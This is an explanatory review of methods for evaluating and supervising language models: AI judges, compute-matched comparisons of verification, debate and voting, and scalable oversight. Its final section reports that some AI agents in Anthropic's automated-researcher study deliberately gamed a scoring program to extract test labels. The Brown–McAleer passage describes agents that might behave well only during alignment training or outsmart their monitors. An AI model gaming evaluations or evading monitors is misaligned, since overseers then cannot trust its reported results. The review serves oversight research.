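With few labels, the developer has little data for estimating λ and the variance. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, a standard significance test gave too many false positives when the labelled sample was small, while a permutation test was more reliable. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 human labels. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and advises against using one if it is below 0.2. In the ideal formula, those thresholds correspond to gains of 1.67 and 1.25.

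### Why a judge saves so little at the frontier

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that the squared correlation, ρ², is at most one half when the model under test is at least as good as the judge. Even unlimited AI labels can then at most double the value of the human labels, so they reduce the number of human labels the developer needs by at most half.

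The theorem covers yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct. It requires the share of responses that the judge scores correctly to lie between 0.5 and the share that deserve a yes. The human labels must be a random sample, and the estimate must be unbiased. Dorner and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no other unbiased method beats prediction-powered inference, unless it models how the scores depend on the prompt.

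A short version of the proof replaces each verdict with r, the probability that the response is correct given that verdict. This can't lower the correlation. If r serves as a prediction of the true label, its average squared error e is the average of r(1 − r). The true label has variance b(1 − b), so

ρ² = 1 − e / (b(1 − b))

Now imagine guessing each label at random, saying "correct" with probability r. The guess is right with probability r² + (1 − r)², which averages 1 − 2e. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no more accurate than the model, this guess isn't either, so 1 − 2e is at most b. That makes e at least (1 − b)/2, and substituting it gives

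ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b)

Since b is at most 1, ρ² is at most one half. The last formula limits the gain to 2b, which is stricter than the headline result. For a model that scores 80%, each human label can be worth at most 1.6 labels.

The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model it judges. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the gain can reach 2/ε. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could therefore, in principle, make each human label worth 20. In practice the gains were much smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' responses, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled the value of the human labels.

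A judge can also be highly accurate and still useless. Suppose 95% of a model's responses are safe, and a program labels a random 95% of them safe without reading any. The program is right 90.5% of the time and gets the overall rate of safe responses exactly right, but its labels are uncorrelated with the truth, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

The theorem's condition fits questions with correct answers better than it fits preferences. In an even contest between two chatbots, b is 0.5 however good they are, so the theorem doesn't cover any judge that beats guessing. The savings can still be small. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, its correlation with the human labels in an even contest is 2a − 1. The judge in Banerjee's dollar-matched study agreed with one of the researchers on 76% of conversations, which would make each human label worth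 about 1.4 labels used without the judge. Making each label worth two would take 85% agreement.

### Ways around the limit

Dorner and colleagues point to tasks where judging is much easier than answering, and to better sampling. They tested whether dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects would help, since a judge can be strong in some subjects and weak in others. The gain exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge.

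Another option is to accept a little bias, which the theorem doesn't allow. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) estimates a model's failure rate along with how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. The method uses the human labels to set limits on both of the judge's rates. If the judge caught 16 of 20 failures that people identified, for example, the method would assume that the judge's true detection rate is between about 67% and 87%. It then chooses the failure rate that best fits all the human and AI labels within those limits.

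This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so these figures correspond to roughly 9% and 30% fewer human labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The limits matter less with plenty of labels, because the data are then enough to estimate the judge's error rates well.

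A developer can also use the probability the judge assigns to each category instead of only the most likely category. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three models for these probabilities. They used them to estimate quantities such as how much more often partisan news outlets publish opinion than centrist outlets do, and corrected the estimates with human labels. They report the benefit as an annotation-equivalent budget, the number of human labels that the version without probabilities would need to reach the same accuracy.

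Keeping the probabilities saved a further 5.7–11.9% of human labels for news sentences, 6.8–11.1% for reports of protests and 0–5.7% for comments that might be hate speech, compared with using ordinary AI labels. The study's error figures also allow a rough comparison with using human labels alone. With 500 human labels for news sentences, the typical error was 12.35 percentage points without AI labels and 10.42 with Claude Sonnet 5's probabilities. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the probabilities saved about 29% of human labels. The same calculation for all three models and datasets gives savings of 15% to 38%.

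Correction didn't always reduce error. On the protest reports, all three models' uncorrected labels gave smaller errors than the corrected estimates, because the models' bias added less error than the noise from a small human sample. On news sentences, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected probabilities gave an error of 16.8 points, much larger than the error from human labels alone. A developer needs some human labels to tell which situation applies.

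A developer comparing two models can save more human labels by testing both on the same prompts than by using an AI judge. Gao and colleagues measured this on six translation datasets. With human scores alone, testing the two systems on different inputs raised the variance by an average of 16% on one dataset and 181% on another. With the 181% increase, a developer would need 2.8 times as many human labels for the same precision.

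### When people disagree

Disagreement among people limits what even a perfect judge can save. Suppose two models are evenly matched and a randomly chosen person labels each pair once. A judge might know exactly what share of people prefer each response, but it can't know which person will answer. If two random people agree on a fraction A of the pairs, the highest possible ρ² is 2A − 1, and each human label can do the work of at most

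1 / (2(1 − A))

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which gives a limit of 1.85. The 66% agreement in *AlpacaFarm* gives a limit of 1.47. A larger judge or longer reasoning can't raise either limit.

Labeling many pairs once each measures an average win rate more precisely than labeling fewer pairs several times, although repeated labels make the result for each pair more reliable. If two labelers agree 73% of the time, 1,000 labels on 1,000 different pairs give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Five labels on each of 200 pairs give 2.7 points, because the sample contains fewer prompts.

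A developer who wants to know how opinion divides on each item needs labels from several people per item. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested whether a panel of models could reproduce that division. Thirty-two models judged whether one sentence followed from another, or answered similar questions, on three datasets where many people had labelled every item. The panel's votes matched the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would (2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 on the three datasets). The researchers extrapolated that even an unlimited number of similar judges would match it no better than four people per item.

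Adding judges helps little because they make the same mistakes. When the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If they had erred independently, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

Human labels can have systematic errors too, and prediction-powered inference will reproduce them, since it treats the average human label as the truth. If annotators reward length for its own sake, the corrected estimate will have the same bias. Removing a judge's apparent bias without consulting people is also risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method that corrects for a preference for length. On one set of summaries, people had also given longer ones higher quality scores, and the correction made it harder to identify the best summaries.

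The choice of annotators also adds sampling error. Suppose ten people label 100 pairs each, and their personal leanings typically shift their average answers by five percentage points. Those leanings add an error of about 1.6 points (5/√10), as much as the sampling error from all 1,000 labels. To reduce it, the developer has to recruit more annotators, because more labels from the same ten people won't help, and neither will more AI labels.

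## Do rankings of methods change when compute is matched too?

Rankings can change when compute is matched, at least on questions with a correct answer. Having a model write out checks of its solutions beats a majority vote when both get the same number of solutions, but loses at most practical budgets when both get the same compute. Debate between copies of a model beats a single answer, but usually only matches a majority vote that uses as many model calls. Experiments on learning human preferences have rarely matched compute, so it is unclear how often their rankings would change.

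### Checking solutions or writing more of them

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using extra compute on competition maths problems. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over the final answers of many solutions. Generative verification also generates several checks of each solution and selects the solution with the best average verdict. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and a copy fine-tuned for verification wrote the checks.

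Earlier studies gave verification and self-consistency the same number of solutions, and verification did much better. With 32 checks per solution, it matched self-consistency while using a quarter as many solutions.

But the checks take compute too. The total for each problem is proportional to

S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The fine-tuned verifier could write twice as many tokens as the solver, so λ was 2, and 32 checks raised the cost of each solution from 1 unit to 65. A quarter of the solutions at 65 times the cost comes to about 16 times the compute. Fewer checks per solution can be more economical. Across all the combinations tested, verification first drew level with self-consistency at 8 times the compute.

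Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Verification went on to beat its best result by 3.8%, using 128 times as much compute. (That is about the ratio between the largest set-up tested, 256 solutions with 32 checks each, and 128 unchecked solutions.)

Singhi and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and tests:

| Model and test | Extra compute for verification to draw level | Largest gain reported | Extra compute for that gain |
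|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Score almost doubled | 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA (science) | Not stated | 2.5% | 256× |

The gains are less certain than the compute figures because the test sets were small. The 3.8% gain on MATH is about five problems out of 128, and the 2.5% gain on GPQA is fewer than two out of 64. The compute ratios are large enough that this uncertainty hardly affects the main result.

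Verification does better than the vote at any budget if only the number of solutions is matched. When compute is matched, the vote does better at small budgets but soon stops improving. Verification then does better at large budgets, especially on hard problems, where it improved on the vote by up to 30%. So even a compute-matched comparison can mislead if it covers only one budget.

None of these comparisons counts the verifier's training, which used maths problems with known answers and checks that GPT-4o had written with access to the correct solutions. Self-consistency needed no labels. Without the verifier's training, the same Llama model needed up to 16 times as much compute to verify equally well, so here the labels and GPT-4o's help replaced a lot of inference compute.

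Preference learning also can't use majority voting, the low-compute method that did so well here, because voting requires answers that match, and two chatbot replies almost never do. The practical alternative to a written judgement would usually be a reward model that outputs a single number, which Singhi and colleagues did not test.

### Debate or independent samples

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question separately. They then read one another's answers and revise their own for a few rounds before voting. The first round is the same as self-consistency, so the test of debate is whether the later rounds help more than extra independent samples would.

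*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) limited each method to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Debate used six agents for three rounds, or 18 calls. Self-consistency outperformed debate on four of five datasets and did about as well on the fifth. Its advantage was larger when the researchers counted tokens instead of calls, because debaters use tokens to read each other's answers. The debaters' answers also grew more alike with each round, which left less chance of correcting a shared mistake.

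The simple method didn't always win. Wang and colleagues also tested tree-of-thoughts, which explores partial solutions and abandons the unpromising ones, on a number puzzle called Game of 24. With GPT-4, tree-of-thoughts won by a wide margin even after they accounted for the compute it used, because the other methods levelled off early. With GPT-3.5 it lost to self-consistency, so the ranking depended on the model as well as the compute budget.

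*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeated the comparison with 23 open models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent samples. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
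| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate scored three to seven points higher than a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. Compared with a vote over nine samples, it tied on three tasks and did worse on common sense. Debate corrected more mistakes than it introduced, but the vote corrected as many. Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

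Debate still did worse than voting when teams mixed different models. Across 80 such teams of three, debate scored about one point lower than a vote over nine samples from the same three models.

In the initial runs, debate scored 1.8 points below the vote, but some debates had grown too long for the model's available memory. Agents with no room left to write returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. Rerunning those debates with more room removed almost the whole deficit. Matching the number of calls had not made the comparison fair, because only debate was hitting the memory limit.

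### What counts as the same compute

In that study, debate and the vote made the same number of calls and wrote nearly the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and an answer takes 400, so one independent sample uses 500. Three agents debate for three rounds, each reading every earlier answer at the start of a round. Over nine calls, they write 3,600 tokens, read the question nine times (900 tokens), and read earlier answers 27 times (10,800 tokens), for a total of 15,300 tokens.

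| What the comparison holds equal | Independent samples allowed (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Model calls | 9 |
| Tokens written | 9 |
| Estimated running time | 11 |
| Dollars | 21 |
| All tokens | 31 |

The dollar figure uses GPT-4's 2023 list prices, which were half as much for reading a token as for writing one. The running time uses formulas from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight processors, where reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly proportional to the total number of tokens, since each token read or written takes about two operations per parameter.

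The ranking changes again when methods are matched on waiting time, because independent samples can all run in parallel, whereas a debate has to finish one round before it starts the next.

Training runs raise the same problem, as with DPO and PPO when they are matched on training steps.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison might match: reasoning tokens, all tokens, money, waiting time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. No experiment can match all six, but it doesn't always need to. To show that debate beats a vote, a researcher should give the vote at least as much of the chosen resource as debate gets. To show that debate has no advantage, a researcher only needs a vote that does equally well with no more of that resource. By this rule, debate's larger token budget in the 23-model study strengthens the study's conclusion, since debate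 still only tied.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reexamined nine published studies. A multi-agent system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them it no longer led when the baseline could combine several samples. Many of the original leads were small enough to be due to chance, and six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so the count doesn't show how often such systems fail in general.

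He also ran a test on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 independent samples would use. They got 56.7% right, while a vote over 16 samples got 58.1% with fewer tokens. The 95% interval for debate's advantage at equal tokens ran from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so the test rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

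### Results in debate's favour

Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on the same exam. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions in 34 configurations, with up to 20 times the estimated running time of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%. Self-consistency peaked at 68.7%, debate at 70.0%, and mixture-of-agents, in which models repeatedly combine one another's answers, at 71.4%.

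Each of these accuracies has a margin of error of about three points, which is larger than the leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points. The leads may be more certain than those margins suggest, because the methods answered the same questions, but there are no confidence intervals for the leads themselves. The researchers also compared the best configuration of each method. Debate and mixture-of-agents probably had more chances of a lucky result, because each had two settings to vary and self-consistency had only one.

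Mixture-of-agents configurations were consistently among the most efficient, and the pattern held on a second benchmark. But in the equal-token test with Llama 3.1 8B, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the vote. The larger model may be better at combining answers, or the measure of compute may explain part of the disagreement, since estimated running time counts reading as little compute and so favors methods whose agents read a lot. Wunderlich and colleagues themselves recommend self-consistency when the budget is at most three times that of a single answer.

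In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) compared voting and debate using ten model calls each. GPT-4o inferred features of 1,610 products, such as neckline style, from pictures and titles. A vote over ten answers was right 86.69% of the time, and a debate between two agents over five rounds was right 87.91%.

Another table in the paper lists the same debate at only 86.83%, though its scores on the five product categories average 87.21%. The 87.91% matches the average from picking the best round separately for each category, which a developer couldn't do without already knowing the answers. The arrangement of the ten calls also mattered, since five agents debating for two rounds scored 86.15%, slightly below the vote.

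One result in the paper favors debate more than the headline comparison does. Two agents debating for two rounds scored 87.42% with four calls, 0.73 points above the ten-call vote. This result is promising but weak, because the difference amounts to about 12 products and two rounds was the best of the settings tested.

The test closest to value learning is *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), a safety study in which groups of three models discussed harmful requests for three rounds while another model asked probing questions. The study compared this with having a model critique and revise its own answers using written principles, as in *Constitutional AI*. Self-critique produced fewer tokens per turn, so the study allowed it extra revisions until the token totals roughly matched. Debate still produced fewer unsafe answers.

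Much of that advantage probably came from a memory of lessons learned in earlier debates. Without the memory, 28.9% of one group of models' answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench were unsafe after debate, compared with 8.3% after self-critique. On a second set, made up of conversations, debate did better even without memory (5.8% unsafe against 11.2%). A model called LlamaGuard classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Its classifications also triggered the feedback that went into memory, so the debaters may partly have learned to give answers that LlamaGuard would classify as safe, although it agreed well with human judgements on a sample.

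Asad and colleagues also compared debate with five independent answers to each HarmBench request. On average, 42.7% of those answers were unsafe. Sampling more answers can't be expected to lower that average, because nothing selects among them. If a perfect selector had picked a safe answer whenever one existed, only 29.7% of requests would have ended in an unsafe answer, almost the same as debate's 28.9%. Debate may have done somewhat better than 28.9%, since that figure includes the first round, before the models had read each other's answers. A fair test would use a real selector to choose among the independent answers and count the selector's compute.

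A win at equal compute can also mean little, because both methods may score below random guessing. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents each saw a different part of the evidence. Debate scored 18.2%, and a vote using nearly the same number of tokens scored 1.0%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, and agents that received messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8%.

### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

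Most of these experiments measure whether a group of models answers correctly. In AI safety, debate is also meant to help a weak judge, such as a person, evaluate a stronger model. Copies of one model that see the same question have no new information to give each other, but a critic that is better than the judge at finding mistakes can point out ones the judge would miss. Debate's ties with voting therefore don't show that it fails as a method of supervision.

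*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The paper measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

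| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking themselves when a critic was present. For gpt-oss, the judge had checked the solution in 67–82% of correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% under debate. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

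When debate helped, it usually did so mainly by keeping judges from approving wrong solutions, an error that a policy learns to exploit.

Debate has two speakers and consultancy has one, so the main comparison doesn't match compute. Elasky and colleagues added a second, independent consultant on the programming problems and report that this didn't close the gap. They didn't run this control on the puzzles, where two of the three gains occurred.

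Another of their results partly fills that gap. The critic's opening statement gave the whole benefit, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing. A version with only the opening statement needs a solution and one critique, while full consultancy needs a solution and two speeches defending it. If these texts are similar in length, the version with a critic beats consultancy while generating less text, although a long critique could change that.

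The choice of baseline matters as much as the compute. In most earlier experiments, the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that when debate beats this baseline, it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Giving the consultant more compute wouldn't fix that, since it would only make the case for the wrong answer longer.

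Letting consultants choose their own answers creates a different problem, because current models usually choose to argue for the truth. A judge who believed everything would therefore be right most of the time while providing no supervision. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, and a judge who believed everything would score zero on this measure. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent defends it, and the false answer 0.6 when the agent defends that, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

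In their own test of 100 school maths questions with one judge model, debate did best on this measure, and consultancy did worse than a judge that received no help. The questions and the judge were the same throughout, but the agents wrote more text under some protocols than others.

Elasky's experiment avoids the random assignment, since its proposers defend their own solutions, and macro-F1 mostly corrects for a judge who is too trusting. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything gets 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The results still depend on how honestly today's models argue. The experiment also had no human judges, and a person would need extra time to read a critique, so even a large gain in accuracy per label might be a smaller gain per hour of human work.

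### The missing experiments

Very few value learning experiments vary both human labels and compute, and those that do mostly study a single method. For example, Stiennon and colleagues varied the number of labels and the size of the reward model. Their results show how far a larger model can make up for fewer labels, but they don't rank methods. The comparisons of debate with voting vary compute but use no human preference labels.

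Experiments that rank value learning methods usually match one input and let the other vary widely. Google DeepMind's active querying method generated about eight times as many responses as ordinary RLHF for the same number of labels. In Banerjee's equal-budget comparison, training on synthetic conversations took about 120 times as many steps as training on human data. Either ranking might hold at equal compute, but neither experiment tested this.

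In Singhi's results, one method levelled off while the other kept improving, so either could have won at a single matched budget, depending on its size. This suggests that a value learning experiment testing whether rankings change would need several compute budgets at each of several label counts, with the unit of compute stated. Two methods, three label counts and three budgets make 18 training runs, far fewer than *Balancing the Budget* needed for its small models.

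## When is it right to match only human feedback?

Matching only human feedback is reasonable when qualified judgement is scarce and researchers want to know which method makes the best use of it. The comparison is misleading when they assume the winner is the method that will scale, because its lead may come from extra compute that the losing method could have used just as well.

### Why leave compute free?

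Compute tends to get cheaper, while a qualified person's time does not. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls rapidly, so a method that costs too much to run now may soon be affordable. The fall isn't steady, though. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia processors by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026.

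Paying people may also stop producing good judgements as tasks get harder. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives examples of questions that developers can currently pay people to answer, such as which response is less offensive, or whether a person came to harm during an agent's long task, but it predicts that this approach will eventually stop working. A method that turns compute into better supervision would then be valuable even if it uses compute inefficiently by today's standards.

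Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of AI research is that general methods that exploit growing compute keep overtaking methods built on human expertise. Some safety researchers conclude that safety methods should improve with compute too. Debate would do so if longer debates gave a judge better reason to trust the outcome. But more compute only brings a method closer to its limiting behaviour, so that behaviour has to be something people want. Ordinary RLHF fails this test because, in the limit, the policy maximises the reward model's score even where that score is wrong.

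In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown (2025) presents, on Stephen McAleer's behalf, a more specific case for high-compute alignment. McAleer argues that reinforcement learning with a lot of compute produces capable, goal-directed agents, and that a little RLHF at the end won't reliably align them. An agent might recognise the situations in which it receives alignment training and behave well only there. McAleer also expects capable agents to outsmart the small, trusted models that monitor them. He therefore wants developers to use alignment techniques throughout high-compute training and to build a robust grader for the purpose. One model would search for behaviour that fools the grader, and the grader would learn from its mistakes.

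Brown disagreed with parts of this while presenting it. He thinks more compute amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking but doesn't create fundamentally new ones. He also thinks weaker models may be able to monitor stronger ones, because monitoring is easier than acting. If he is right, some supervision could still require relatively little compute. He added that training the grader requires a ground truth to show whether the other model has fooled it. A grader trained this way might be robust only on tasks where someone already knows the right answer.

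A strict compute limit can also reject a good method too early. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls expecting debate and related methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. A compute-matched test on small models would have shown that debate didn't work, with no sign that it might work later.

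### What a free input can hide

The simplest objection to matching only human feedback is that extra compute often improves results in ordinary ways, such as by averaging more of a judge's verdicts. Experiments on maths problems show that a ranking of methods can reverse once the simple method gets the same compute.

Small technical choices can affect results as much as a new idea. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling on its pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. A team that made this change only in its own method could easily attribute the gain to something else.

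Growing budgets don't necessarily make an expensive method affordable. Suppose a method needs 50 calls to the model it supervises for every call a simpler method needs. When developers move to a model ten times as large, both methods cost ten times as much, and the ratio is still 50. The expensive method gets easier to afford only if developers spend some of their growing budgets on supervision instead of larger models.

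Some methods need compute that grows faster than any plausible budget. The number of model calls in the self-labelling method ICM, for example, grows with the square of the number of examples, so labelling 128,000 examples would take about 16 billion calls, a million times as many as labelling 128. A budget that quadrupled every year would take ten years to grow that much. Developers can redesign such a method, as Anthropic's researchers did when they used ICM on Claude, but they would not see the need to from a label-matched comparison on 128 examples.

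### Does label efficiency matter at all?

Matching the number of labels precisely makes little sense if labels aren't scarce. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a sceptical post about oversight research, presents it as the default view in the field that researchers needn't worry about how many labels RLHF uses. On this view, a developer could in the limit pay everyone to give feedback, and in practice a few thousand samples or a written constitution seem good enough.

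The post disagrees, arguing that getting AI systems to perform even simple behaviours safely will probably require better label efficiency, because all the human labour available won't be enough to make them robust. But Christiano raises the possibility that later models will predict people's judgements so well that developers use those predictions instead of collecting new specialised labels.

Whether it is right to match only human feedback depends on the task. Five thousand quick comparisons cost $3,350 at Lee's price of $0.67 each, so a method that halves the number needed saves less than $2,000. If each judgement takes a specialist a full day at $100 an hour, 5,000 of them cost $4 million and take 40,000 hours of expert time, which may not be available to buy. Matching only human feedback is much easier to defend when judgements need this much expert work, but most published experiments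 study tasks with quick judgements.

### Three meanings of "scalable"

Researchers call a method scalable for at least three different reasons, and each requires its own experiment.

| What "scalable" means | What the experiment varies | What it holds equal | Evidence against the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance keeps rising with compute | Compute | Human labels | The curve flattens or turns down |
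| The labels needed stay bounded as tasks grow | Length or difficulty of the task | Target accuracy | The number of labels needed keeps growing |
| Supervision still works when the model exceeds its supervisor | The gap in ability | The method of supervision | The model learns the supervisor's mistakes |

**Rising with compute.** *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives a formula for this test. If C is the compute used and R₀ the starting pass rate, the pass rate is

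R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Here is an invented example in which both methods start at 0.2 and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway there with 1,000 units of compute. The other has a ceiling of 0.6 but needs 3,000 units to get halfway.

| Compute | Method with the lower ceiling | Method with the higher ceiling |
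|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Someone who stopped an experiment at 1,000 units would choose the wrong method for a large run. Fitting a curve to early results can reveal this. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 processor-hours of one run closely predicted the rest, up to 100,000.

The formula comes from work on maths problems with checkable answers, and it needs care when the reward comes from human labels. Its curve can only rise or level off, but real quality can fall when a policy exploits the reward model's errors. Researchers would have to measure quality with fresh human judgements and check for a peak before extrapolating.

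Debate can keep the number of human labels fixed as arguments get longer. Suppose two debaters disagree about the conclusion of an argument with 1,024 steps. Each states what the argument has established by the halfway point. If they disagree there, the mistake is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After they repeat this ten times, one disputed step is left, and a person judges only that step. An argument twice as long needs one more round of debate but still only one human label.

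According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate prove that some protocols need only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim. An experiment could test this on tasks of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps by counting the human judgements needed to reach the same accuracy on each. The result would depend on whether the task divides into steps that people can judge separately, and many questions about values may not divide this way.

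**Exceeding the supervisor.** Arbital's *Scalable AI control* calls a technique scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. The essay gives imitation as an example of a technique that doesn't scale. A car that learns to copy human drivers will also copy their delay in reacting to brake lights, however good the learning system is. Under this definition, a scalable technique can make each new system slightly harder to deploy, say by 1%, but it can't depend on insights nobody has had yet.

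Researchers can test this with today's models in several ways:

- In weak-to-strong supervision, introduced in *Weak to strong generalization*, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and researchers who have the correct labels check whether it does better than its teacher.
- People can supervise a model on questions too hard for them. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without help.
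- Researchers can vary the gap itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues that estimates how often oversight succeeds as the model gets further ahead of its overseer.

An average score can hide the failures that matter most here. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on exactly the cases its weak teacher misjudges.

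A method can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, an AI judge that needs no new human labels meets the condition on labels no matter how large the task is, but a policy may still learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors.

### Automated researchers as a test of extrapolation

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, shows how a result can look decisive in a small experiment and then fail to carry over. Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned AI agents to improve weak-to-strong supervision. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

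They measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A student's PGR is 0 if it does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

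Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in compute and model calls.

#### Unequal effort and unequal feedback

The agents put in far more effort than the people did. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. A closer comparison would have spent $18,000 on an automated search through settings of the four existing methods. That would have shown how much of the gain came from the agents' ideas and how much from making so many attempts.

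The agents had no training labels, but they also received feedback through scores. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. An agent that changes one prediction and sees its score go up has learned the correct label for that example. Some agents did this deliberately, and others kept whichever random starting points scored well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. Even without cheating, choosing the best of many scored attempts uses information from the test labels. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

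#### What carried over

The best method did well on two other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second method tested scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse.

A production-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it used a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at production scale.

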